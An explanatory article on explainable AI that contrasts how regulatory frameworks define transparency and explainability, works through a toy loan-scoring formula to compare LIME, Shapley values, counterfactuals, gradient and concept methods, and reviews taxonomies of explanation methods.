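# The purposes of explainability in trustworthy AI and how explanation methods are classified

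## What explainability means and how it differs from transparency

Explainability is the degree to which a given audience can understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an output, or how the system behaves in general. The output may be a credit score, a diagnosis or a paragraph of text. The audience may be the engineer who built the system, the doctor who uses it, or the person whose loan application it scored. An explanation that helps the engineer may be useless to the applicant. Governments and standards bodies count explainability among the properties of "trustworthy AI", along with fairness, safety, privacy and others. The research field that develops explanation methods is called explainable AI, or XAI.

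### Why a trained model can be opaque to its makers

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's program refuses every applicant whose debts exceed half their income, a programmer put that threshold in the code, and anyone who can read the code can find it. In machine learning, developers instead choose a general form for the model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its weights), and supply examples with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses their final values.

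The developers can look up all these numbers but cannot translate them into reasons. A single weight in a neural network does not usually stand for anything like "debts above half of income"; it contributes to many outputs, and its effect on each depends on the values of many other weights. A complete print-out would therefore not explain why one applicant failed. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides from the US defence research agency DARPA, described machine learning models as "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand".

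Some models are much easier to read than others. A short decision tree, which sorts cases through a handful of yes-or-no questions, fits on a page. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha put decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end of a scale and deep neural networks at the accurate but less explainable end. They called their graph of this trade-off "notional", meaning that it showed what they expected rather than measured data.

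Secrecy is a separate obstacle to understanding a system. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) wrote in *AI4People* that the workings of AI are often "invisible or unintelligible to all but (at best) the most expert observers". A model is invisible when the company that owns it keeps it private. Disclosure solves that problem, but it doesn't make an unintelligible model easier to understand. Most of the difference between transparency and explainability is the difference between making a model visible and making it intelligible.

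### Three terms and one refused loan

Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use and making information about its data, purpose and limits available. Machine learning researchers often use "interpretability" to mean how far a person can follow a model's workings by reading the model's own rules or weights. Explainability is broader than interpretability because it covers both models that people can read directly and opaque models for which a separate method produces an explanation afterwards.

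A lender can be transparent about its model and still be unable to explain a particular decision. Suppose it scores applications with a large neural network. Its website lists the data sources (credit files, bank transactions and the application form) and says that a model makes the first decision. It also reports how many applicants scored as safe later defaulted, and how many good borrowers the model turned away in a trial. The lender then refuses an applicant with a steady salary, who telephones to ask why. The staff can see the score and the cut-off, but nobody at the company knows whether the refusal resulted from a recent change of address, an old missed payment, or some combination of the two with a dozen other factors. The published error rates can't answer the applicant's question because they describe thousands of applicants together.

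A system can also be explainable without being transparent. Another lender might use a ten-line points table and tell each refused applicant which lines lowered their score, while publishing nothing about where its data come from or how often the table is wrong. Applicants could understand their own refusals, but a journalist or regulator would have no way to judge whether the system works.

Many authors use the terms interchangeably. ITI, a trade body of technology companies, warned policymakers about this in its *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022), which treats explainability and interpretability as parts of transparency. CERRE (2022), a European think tank on regulation, instead classed transparency duties as a kind of explainability in its notes on a discussion of the European Union's then-proposed AI Act. It used "global" explainability to mean telling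 users how an algorithm works overall, where it is weak, how its developers trained it and for which settings it is approved, "much like a warning notice accompanying a medicine". By that definition, the first lender already offers a kind of explainability, although it cannot explain any individual refusal.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared the XAI literature with the EU's proposed AI Act and found "fundamental differences" over what transparency and explainability are. They wanted the definitions aligned so that regulation would translate into suitable technical practice. Otherwise, a developer could use a well-regarded explanation method and still not provide what legislators intended.

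### How four frameworks divide the ground

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) combines transparency and explainability in one principle. Its ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and revised it in 2023 and 2024. The third of the Recommendation's five principles for trustworthy AI is headed "Transparency and explainability", but the text underneath does not use the word "explainability". Under this principle, those who deploy or operate AI "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems". They should provide information so that people have a general understanding of AI systems, know when they are dealing with one, understand output that affects them, and can challenge output that harms them.

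The aim of understanding the output amounts to explainability, though the text does not use that name for it. The ministers called for "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the data, factors, processes or logic behind a prediction or decision. Of the four aims, this is the only one to which they attached its own condition, "where feasible and useful". An organisation that discloses its use of AI but gives no reasons for individual outputs can therefore cite the wording of the principle in its defence.

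In the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency starts with disclosing that AI is in use and extends to how people develop, train, operate and deploy a system. It does not generally extend to source code, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome "to understand how it was arrived at". An explanation can take several forms, including the main factors in a decision, the determinant factors, or the reason similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome. A refused loan applicant might learn, for instance, why a colleague on the same salary got the loan. The OECD also warns that explainability may reduce accuracy, privacy and security, and add costs that could fall hardest on small firms.

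The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements from an expert group convened by the Commission. Explanation falls under one of them, transparency. In the Commission's summary, transparency also covers traceability, telling people when they are interacting with an AI system, and informing them of the system's capabilities and limits. Both the system and its decisions should be explained in a form "adapted to the stakeholder concerned". By this standard, the quality of an explanation depends on its audience, so one that satisfies an auditor does not fulfil the duty to an applicant. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Such a checklist is one example of a governance tool, a term that also covers software, standards, certificates and courses meant to help put AI principles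 into practice.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with the system, whether or not they realise it. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability is what the output means given the system's purpose. NIST also pairs transparency with the question "what happened", explainability with "how", and interpretability with "why".

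For the refused applicant, "what happened" is that a model scored the file and the score fell below the cut-off. "How" is the way the network turned the entries in the file into that score. "Why" is that, say, two missed payments last year led the lender to expect a default. NIST uses "interpretability" differently from most XAI researchers. It advises addressing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which most XAI researchers would call an explanation. They use "interpretable model" to mean a model simple enough to read. NIST is revising the framework, so this vocabulary may change.

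Floridi and colleagues coined a broader term, "explicability", which combines an answer to "how does it work?" with an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" Their committee of twelve experts compared six earlier sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, with the four principles of bioethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. The four covered most of the same content but not the need to understand AI decision-making and hold it to account, so the committee added explicability as the missing principle. All six documents had referred to this need, but under different labels. The Asilomar principles used "transparency", a House of Lords committee used "intelligibility", a European ethics group used "accountability", and the Partnership on AI wanted systems to be "understandable and interpretable".

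They argued for explicability mainly as a means to the other four principles. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it does. They cannot sensibly choose to delegate a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place. Holding the responsible organisation to account when something goes wrong requires some understanding of why it happened. This is a good argument for wanting both halves of explicability, but one can exist without the other. For example, a lender can name the manager who answers for its credit model while admitting that it cannot explain the model's scores.

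### From expert systems to AI principles

Demands for explanation are much older than these documents. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) traces them to expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules and flourished in the 1980s. The best-known early example, MYCIN, dates from the 1970s and helped doctors diagnose bacterial infections and choose treatments. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), MYCIN offered "Why" and "How" explanations by showing the chain of inferences that led to its conclusion. Although every rule was legible, users did not always get the explanations they wanted. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that this first generation of programs could paraphrase the rules they had applied but could not justify them, for example by giving the medical grounds for a two-week course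 of antibiotics. A successor, NEOMYCIN, added explicit problem-solving strategies so that it could be used for teaching. This history suggests that making a model readable does not automatically explain it.

When machine learning replaced hand-written rules, systems lost even the readable trace those rules had provided. DARPA planned a research programme on the problem in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Gunning and Aha report that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. The programme was aimed at end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to pursue. Its planners held that explanations should be judged by how well they helped people, which required experiments with human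 users. They proposed to measure users' satisfaction, their mental picture of the system, their task performance and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

By 2019 there were so many statements of AI principles that *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019) warned that their "sheer volume" threatened "to overwhelm and confuse". Nearly all of them asked for something like explainability, but they meant it to help different people. DARPA wanted soldiers and analysts to know when to trust a machine. The OECD wanted people to be able to challenge decisions that harm them, and some laws support this aim with a right to an explanation. NIST adds that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit. An explanation that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly.

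It also matters whether anyone supplies tools for producing explanations. Research from 2026 found that fewer catalogued governance tools address explainability than transparency, fairness or robustness, but such counts depend partly on whether the cataloguer treats explanation as part of transparency. This leaves open whether governance tools neglect explainability and, if they do, why.

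## How the main explanation methods work, shown on one loan decision

A refused loan applicant can receive several different explanations of the same decision, because explanation methods answer different questions. A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences plain. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this invented formula:

score = 20 + 30I + 20H + 20IH + 10J

I, H and J are each either 1 or 0. I is 1 if the applicant's income is above a set level, H is 1 if the payment history is clean, and J is 1 if the job is permanent. The term 20IH adds 20 points only when I and H are both 1, so a good income counts for more alongside a clean history. Statisticians call this an interaction. The lender approves everyone who scores 60 or more.

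The applicant has a permanent job, an income below the line and some missed payments. In the order income, history, job, this profile is (0,0,1). It scores 20 + 10 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan. Only eight profiles are possible:

| Profile (I,H,J) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 20 | refuse |
| (0,0,1), the applicant | 30 | refuse |
| (0,1,0) | 40 | refuse |
| (0,1,1) | 50 | refuse |
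| (1,0,0) | 50 | refuse |
| (1,0,1) | 60 | approve |
| (1,1,0) | 90 | approve |
| (1,1,1) | 100 | approve |

### Reading the formula itself

Without any other tools, anyone who has the formula can see why the loan was refused. The applicant received the 20 points that everyone gets and 10 for the permanent job, but none for income or history. A formula this short is an inherently interpretable model. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

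The formula also shows the lender's whole policy. To get a loan, an applicant must have an income above the threshold plus a clean history, a permanent job or both, which gives three approved profiles.

Even so, the formula does not determine how many points the applicant lost to each shortcoming. An applicant with all three advantages scores 100, 70 points more than this one. Low income accounts for 30 of the missing points and the missed payments for 20, but the remaining 20 come from the interaction and belong to neither factor alone. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, studied this problem at the bank Wells Fargo. They noted that reasons for a refusal are easy to calculate when a model adds up separate contributions, and harder once it contains interactions.

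Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so researchers explain it with post-hoc methods, which they apply after training. Some of these methods only require submitting inputs and seeing outputs, so they would work on the loan model even if the lender kept the formula secret.

### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

One approach is to imitate the complex model with a simple one near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs them through the model and records the outputs. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, then fits a simple model to the results. This imitation is a local surrogate. It is usually a linear equation with a few terms, and its coefficients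 are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

f is the original model, and πₓ gives more weight to points closer to the input x. L is the sum of squared differences between the outputs of f and g, weighted by πₓ. Ω penalises complicated surrogates, such as those with too many terms for a person to take in.

For the loan, take the applicant and the three neighbours who differ in a single entry. The applicant scores 30. With a higher income the score would be 60, with a clean history 50, and without the permanent job 20. A linear equation with a constant and three slopes fits these four points exactly, whatever their weights:

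surrogate score = 20 + 30I + 20H + 10J

The slopes are 30 for income, 20 for history and 10 for the job. They show how the score would respond to changes near this applicant. The surrogate misses the interaction because none of the four profiles has both a good income and a clean history. For (1,1,1) it predicts 80, while the true score is 100. Both scores pass, so the error doesn't affect the decision, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how far the applicant was from the best possible score. Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for credit refusals on similar grounds, arguing that the refused applicant and an approved one may be too far apart for any straight-line approximation to fit both.

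Widening the neighbourhood changes the slopes. If all eight profiles count equally, the best-fitting slopes are 40 for income, 30 for history and 10 for the job. This surrogate gives 95 for (1,1,1), which is closer to the model's actual output, but it gives the applicant 25 instead of 30. Both sets of slopes are calculated correctly, but they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, and whoever sets up the method has to choose between them.

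In practice, LIME usually has too many possible inputs to try them all, so it samples altered copies at random, which adds another source of variation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) reports that the coefficients differed across 100 runs on the same case, each with 5,000 altered copies. Their ranking can also change, so two runs might give an applicant different main reasons.

LIME deletes words from text and greys out patches of similar pixels in images. The output is a short list of words or patches with a weight for each. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring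 how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing users the result.

The same idea extends to language models. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, changed the words of a prompt, measured how much the model's output shifted each time, and fitted a weighted linear surrogate to the shifts. The result is a heatmap of the prompt, where darker words had more influence on the answer.

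### Dividing the shortfall among the inputs

LIME's slopes describe what would happen if something changed. An applicant may instead want to know how many points each factor cost. Feature attribution methods answer by giving each input a number for its contribution to the output. One widely used family borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the gains of a joint venture among its members. The members join one at a time, each receives credit for the gain at the moment of joining, and the Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is

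φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins S.

To use the formula on a model, someone has to define v(S), since a credit model cannot score an applicant with no income entry. A simple choice is to compare the applicant with a reference profile. The inputs in S take the applicant's values, and the rest take the reference's. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, called this version Baseline Shapley.

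The reference is the ideal profile (1,1,1), which scores 100. The applicant scores 30, so there are 70 points to divide. The job entry is the same in both profiles, so it receives 0. Switching income first lowers the score from 100 to 50, and then switching history lowers it by another 20. In the opposite order, history lowers the score by 40 and income by 30. The averages are −40 for income and −30 for history, which add up to the whole gap. Nair and colleagues derived the same rule without starting from game theory, by averaging the two routes from one profile to the other. For two factors, the rule gives each half of the interaction, so income gets its own 30 points plus 10 of the shared 20.

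A second comparison uses someone with a clean history but a low income and no permanent job, (0,1,0), who scores 40. Income receives 0 because it is the same in both profiles. History receives −20 and the job +10, which accounts for the gap of 10 points. Income was the leading reason in the earlier comparison but is not a reason in this one, although the applicant and the model are the same.

Two other reference points show how widely the attributions can vary. The first is (1,0,1), the only profile exactly at the pass mark. The second uses all eight profiles, averaging the attributions calculated against each and treating the profiles as equally common.

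| Reference | Its score | Income | History | Job | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 100 | −40 | −30 | 0 | −70 |
| (1,0,1) | 60 | −30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| (0,1,0) | 40 | 0 | −20 | +10 | −10 |
| All eight profiles | 55 on average | −17.5 | −12.5 | +5 | −25 |

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on Shapley values, uses a comparison like the one in the last row. It starts from the model's average output and shows how each input moves the output up or down from there. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes such attributions as answers to the contrastive question of why the model gave this output rather than the average. It adds that there may be no real case with the average output, as in the loan model, where the average is 55 but nobody can score 55.

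An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data, such as credit files, rarely offer a neutral reference point. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the criteria for choosing a reference can be unclear. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proposes that the person receiving the explanation should choose the reference to pose a specific question. A refused applicant would be unlikely to choose (0,1,0), because it represents an applicant who was also refused. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) gives a more modest rule, that whoever supplies the attributions should also report the reference.

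US lenders have some freedom in this choice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on refusal notices, allows several ways of selecting reasons from a credit score. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. In the loan model, both comparisons make income the leading reason, but only the second counts the missed payments against the applicant.

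In larger models, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a lender and compared refused applicants with people who had narrowly passed. Switching from a random sample of narrow passes to those most similar to each refused applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. At least in this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason more than the model's errors did.

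In one extreme case, the applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The randomly drawn group also used 53% on average, so credit use explained almost none of the gap and missed payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the leading reason when the applicant was compared with them.

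Lundberg and Lee justified Shapley values by proving that they are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing input must receive zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input matters more. Sundararajan and Najmi replied that the proof gives a unique answer only once v(S) is defined, and that different definitions give very different results.

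In the original definition of SHAP, v(S) is the average output among cases that share the known inputs. An input can then receive credit just because it is correlated with something the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet all seven received non-zero attributions. Similarly, a lender's explanation could list an applicant's postcode as a reason for refusal even if the model never used it. Baseline Shapley gives unused inputs zero credit, but it sometimes scores combinations of values that no real applicant has.

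Calculating Shapley values exactly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs require 8 model runs for each reference, and thirty require more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee found that if LIME's regression uses one particular set of weights in place of its hand-picked ones, the slopes it produces are Shapley values. Software can then estimate them from a sample of input combinations.

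### Finding a change that would win approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a statement, they searched for an altered input x′ by solving

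min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target output y′, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The second term, d, measures how far the altered input is from the original x. In practice, the search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

In this example, the target is 60 and d counts the changed entries. If λ is 0.001, the objective is 0.001 × 30² = 0.9 for the unchanged applicant and 1 for a higher income, which counts as one change. The unchanged applicant has the lower value, so the search has not yet found an approval. If λ is 0.01, the objective is 9 for the unchanged applicant, 2 for a clean history and 1 for a higher income. The higher income now has the lowest value, as it does for every larger λ. It is also the only single change that wins approval, because a clean history would raise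 the score only to 50 and the applicant already has a permanent job.

Yet the comparison with (0,1,0) gave income a contribution of zero. Both results are correct. The applicant and that other person both have low incomes, so income cannot explain why one scores 30 and the other 40, but it still keeps both of them from getting a loan. A lender that reported only the attribution would point the applicant to the missed payments, and the applicant could fix their payment record and be refused again.

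The counterfactual does not mention payment history, although a clean history is worth 20 points to this applicant and 40 to one with a higher income. Wachter and colleagues made a similar point about race. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant. The single change is also fragile, because an applicant with only the higher income would fall back to 50 on losing the permanent job. With a clean history as well, the score would be 90 even without the job. Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several different counterfactuals because the smallest change is not always the most useful or achievable.

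Which change counts as "smallest" depends on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction slightly above the mean. They searched for the smallest change that would have made the prediction exactly average. With an ordinary squared distance, the result was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. After they scaled each input by how much it typically varies and switched to a measure that favours changing few inputs, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. The search also produced impossible values, such as a fractional value for race, until they restricted it to values in the data.

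### Gradients and saliency maps

The methods so far work by trying out altered inputs. If a model's formula is smooth, as a neural network's usually is, software can directly calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. If the loan model's letters can take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient at the applicant's values is 30 for income, 20 for history and 10 for the job, the same as the slopes of the first surrogate. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves more generally that when the underlying model is linear, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the gradient.

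*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied gradients to image classifiers. The software calculates how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change with each pixel, and displays the results in an image called a saliency map. Bright areas show where a small change would affect the score most. The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

These maps tend to be noisy. A variant called Grad-CAM instead uses a late layer of the network, which holds a set of coarse grids that respond to different visual patterns. The software averages the gradient over each grid to find how important its pattern is for the class (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). It then adds up the grids, using these averages as weights, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The output is a blurred heatmap of the regions that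 supported the class.

A gradient at one point can miss effects that appear only after a larger change. In the loan model, the applicant's gradient does not reflect the 20-point interaction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that addresses this by choosing a reference, such as an all-black image, and moving in a straight line from it to the actual input. The method averages the gradient along the line and multiplies each input's average by the change in that input. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the reference and at the actual input. From (1,1,1) to the applicant, the average gradient is 40 for income and 30 for history, and both inputs fall by 1. The contributions are −40, −30 and 0, the same as the Shapley values for that reference.

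### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution uses past examples to explain why the model learned to give this applicant 30 points, which the previous methods do not explain. It lists training examples and estimates, for each one, how the model's output would have differed if the developers had left that example out of training.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the applicant's score of 30 is the percentage of past borrowers with the same profile who repaid, and that there were exactly ten such borrowers, of whom three repaid and seven defaulted. Removing one who defaulted would raise the score to three out of nine, or about 33. Removing one who repaid would lower it to two out of nine, or about 22. Each borrower who repaid therefore had more influence on the score than each one who defaulted.

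Measuring each training example's effect directly would mean retraining the model once per example, so for large models researchers usually estimate the effect. Influence functions, for instance, use gradients to approximate how the trained weights would shift if one example counted for slightly less, and how that shift would alter the output. Listing the most influential examples can reveal a mislabelled loan record or show that a few unusual cases drove a decision, but it does not show which part of the file the applicant would need to change.

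### Looking for concepts and circuits inside the network

Pixels and individual words are often too small to be useful units of explanation. With concept-based methods, researchers look for larger ideas in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In one approach, they collect examples of a chosen concept, such as striped objects, along with unrelated examples, and find the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups. They then push the activations in that direction and measure how the output changes, which gives a number for how sensitive a prediction such as "zebra" is to the concept "stripes". A lender could use the same method to test whether a network that reads bank statements responds to signs of irregular income.

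A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without a list chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list of numbers and then rebuild the original activations from that list. During training, a penalty keeps all but a few of these numbers at zero for any given input. Researchers look at the inputs that make a number largest and label it accordingly, for example "legal language" or "overdue payment". For a new input, the output is a short list of active concepts and their strengths. An active concept may not affect the first network's answer, so researchers also raise or lower its strength and check whether the answer changes.

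Circuit analysis studies how the parts of a network work together to compute an output. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. For example, a network might give the same eight scores as the loan formula and have one internal unit that switches on only when both income and history are good. If researchers disabled this unit, the score for (1,1,1) would fall from 100 to 80, while the applicant's score would stay at 30. If they instead copied the unit's active value from the (1,1,1) run into the applicant's run, the applicant's score would rise from 30 to 50. The two experiments would show that the unit adds the 20-point interaction. Circuit analysis produces a diagram of the connected parts and their effects, which is more useful to engineers than to loan applicants.

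### A language model's written reasoning

A large language model can also write an explanation in ordinary sentences. It may write out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or give reasons afterwards when a user asks. These explanations are easier to read than those from any other method, and the reader doesn't need access to the model's weights. The text shows what reasons the model gives for its output.

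When a language model explains its answer in writing, the explanation is also generated text, and the computation behind the answer may have been different. Suppose a language model explained the loan formula's decision to the applicant by writing, "We could not approve your application because of missed payments." The sentence is clear and plausible, and missed payments did lower the score. But a clean history would have raised it only to 50, and the lender would still have refused the loan. Anyone can quickly check this explanation against the formula, but to check a large model's explanation, researchers have to change the model's inputs or internal activations and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

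## How methods and purposes are classified

Researchers most often classify explanation methods by three distinctions. A model is either inherently interpretable or needs a post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc method is either model-agnostic, needing only inputs and outputs, or model-specific, using the internals of one kind of model. An explanation is either local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour. These distinctions describe what a method requires and covers, but not its purpose. Other researchers have therefore listed the purposes of explanations, and a few have tried to connect them to the methods.

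### What the three distinctions leave out

Whether a model counts as inherently interpretable depends partly on its size. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) describe three grades of readability, taken from Zachary Lipton. A person can hold a simulatable model in mind as a whole. A decomposable model is too big for that, but each part makes sense separately. In the weakest grade, algorithmic transparency, people understand the model's mathematics but can't work through its calculations. The loan formula is simulatable. With 400 terms it would be decomposable at best, and the lender might want a post-hoc method to summarise it.

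The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods matters most to outsiders. If the lender's website returned scores, a consumer group could submit test applications and fit a LIME surrogate to the results, but it could not calculate gradients without access to the network. Some methods come in both forms. Software can estimate Shapley values from inputs and outputs alone, while a variant called TreeSHAP uses the internal structure of decision-tree models.

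Some authors add a "cohort" level between local and global explanations for groups of cases, such as all refused applicants with permanent jobs. The same model can also be readable at one level but not at another. Speith (2022) points out in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that a very large decision tree may be hard to understand as a whole even though anyone can trace how it classified one case.

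### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or discussed taxonomies of explanation methods. Only the three distinctions appeared in all eleven. The papers otherwise organised the field in four ways.

Functioning-based taxonomies group methods by how they extract information from a model. Methods in the "local perturbation" category alter the input slightly and record how the output changes. Methods in other categories exploit the model's structure (for example, through gradients), combine several explanations into one, simplify the model's architecture, or extract examples. Speith recommends this approach to developers of new methods because they need to know which techniques already exist.

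Result-based taxonomies group methods by whether they produce importance scores for the inputs, a surrogate model, or examples. This suits people choosing a method for an application, who usually know what kind of explanation their users need. Many people can read examples and importance scores without training, but Speith considers surrogate models more suitable for people with a solid background in machine learning.

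Conceptual taxonomies treat the three common distinctions as separate dimensions and give each method a value on each. Authors can add other dimensions, such as the output format or the type of prediction problem. Speith thinks this approach works best for people who want an overview of the field, including researchers from other disciplines. But Sokol and Flach, whose work the review covers, proposed more than 30 dimensions, which is too many for an overview.

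Mixed taxonomies are trees that split methods by whether they are post-hoc, then by whether they are model-agnostic, and finally into explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith recommends them to newcomers, partly because the papers that use them cover so many methods, but also calls their layout "highly misleading". The four final categories overlap, although the tree makes them look like alternatives. LIME belongs in all four because it fits a simplified model, gives each feature a weight, can show the weights as highlighted patches of an image, and explains a single case. The recommendation is odd because newcomers are the least likely to notice this overlap.

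Authors also classify the same method differently. Speith compared how five of the papers classified seven well-known methods. LIME appeared under surrogate models, simplification and feature importance. Counterfactuals were a "local explanation" in one paper and an "example-based" one in another. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept such as stripes, was a "concept model" in one paper and a "meta-explanation" in another.

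Some of these disagreements are only about wording, since "simplification" and "surrogate model" mean much the same thing here. Others could mislead someone choosing a method. One paper listed integrated gradients as gradient-based, and another listed it under local perturbations. Both labels are defensible because the method calculates gradients at a series of altered inputs between a reference input and the real one. But a reader who looked under perturbation for a method to use on a closed model would find integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals.

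Speith proposed three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that adds functioning, result and output format to the conceptual dimensions and lets a method have several values on the same dimension. The second is a searchable database of methods classified this way. The third is a set of decision trees that use questions to guide people to a method, with separate trees for areas where lives are at stake and for researchers from outside computer science.

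The combined taxonomy removes the contradictions over LIME, but it still puts counterfactuals and TCAV together under feature relevance. Speith acknowledges that they are quite different, because a counterfactual changes inputs the model already has, while TCAV tests a concept that the user defines. Speith suggests adding another layer of subcategories. Each such addition makes the taxonomy more accurate but also harder to take in, and Speith had already criticized the 30 dimensions for being hard to take in.

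### Schemes for choosing or describing a method

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a decision tree for choosing explanation methods, designed for IBM's AI Explainability 360. This open-source toolkit includes eight explanation methods and two measures of explanation quality. Users first decide whether they want a fixed or an interactive explanation, and whether it should cover the data or the model. For a model, they choose between a local and a global explanation. They then choose among a model that people can read directly, a model that produces its own explanations, and a post-hoc method. Finally, they choose the form of the explanation, such as features, sample cases or a surrogate.

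An example with three people at a bank shows how the tree is used. For a loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant, the tree leads to a method that finds similar applicants in the data. If earlier officers wrote down their reasons, the officer can instead use a method that learns to give reasons in the same terms. For a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, it leads to a contrastive method, which identifies what was sufficient for the decision and what had to be absent. For an executive who wants assurance about the model's general behaviour, it leads to a global surrogate.

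The tree separates these three people well, but it helps less in choosing among methods for the applicant. Arya and colleagues put LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals in the same final category as the contrastive method. These methods can highlight different factors, as the Shapley values and the counterfactual did for the loan, but the tree has no question about whether the applicant wants to understand the refusal or reverse it.

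Still, the IBM team paid more attention to audiences than most toolkit developers at the time. They compared nine toolkits, including their own, and credited only theirs with explanations for particular kinds of people. They organised the software by the steps of building a model, rather than by the tree's categories, because its main users would be data scientists and developers. In the tree, they put a question mark wherever the toolkit had no method for a category.

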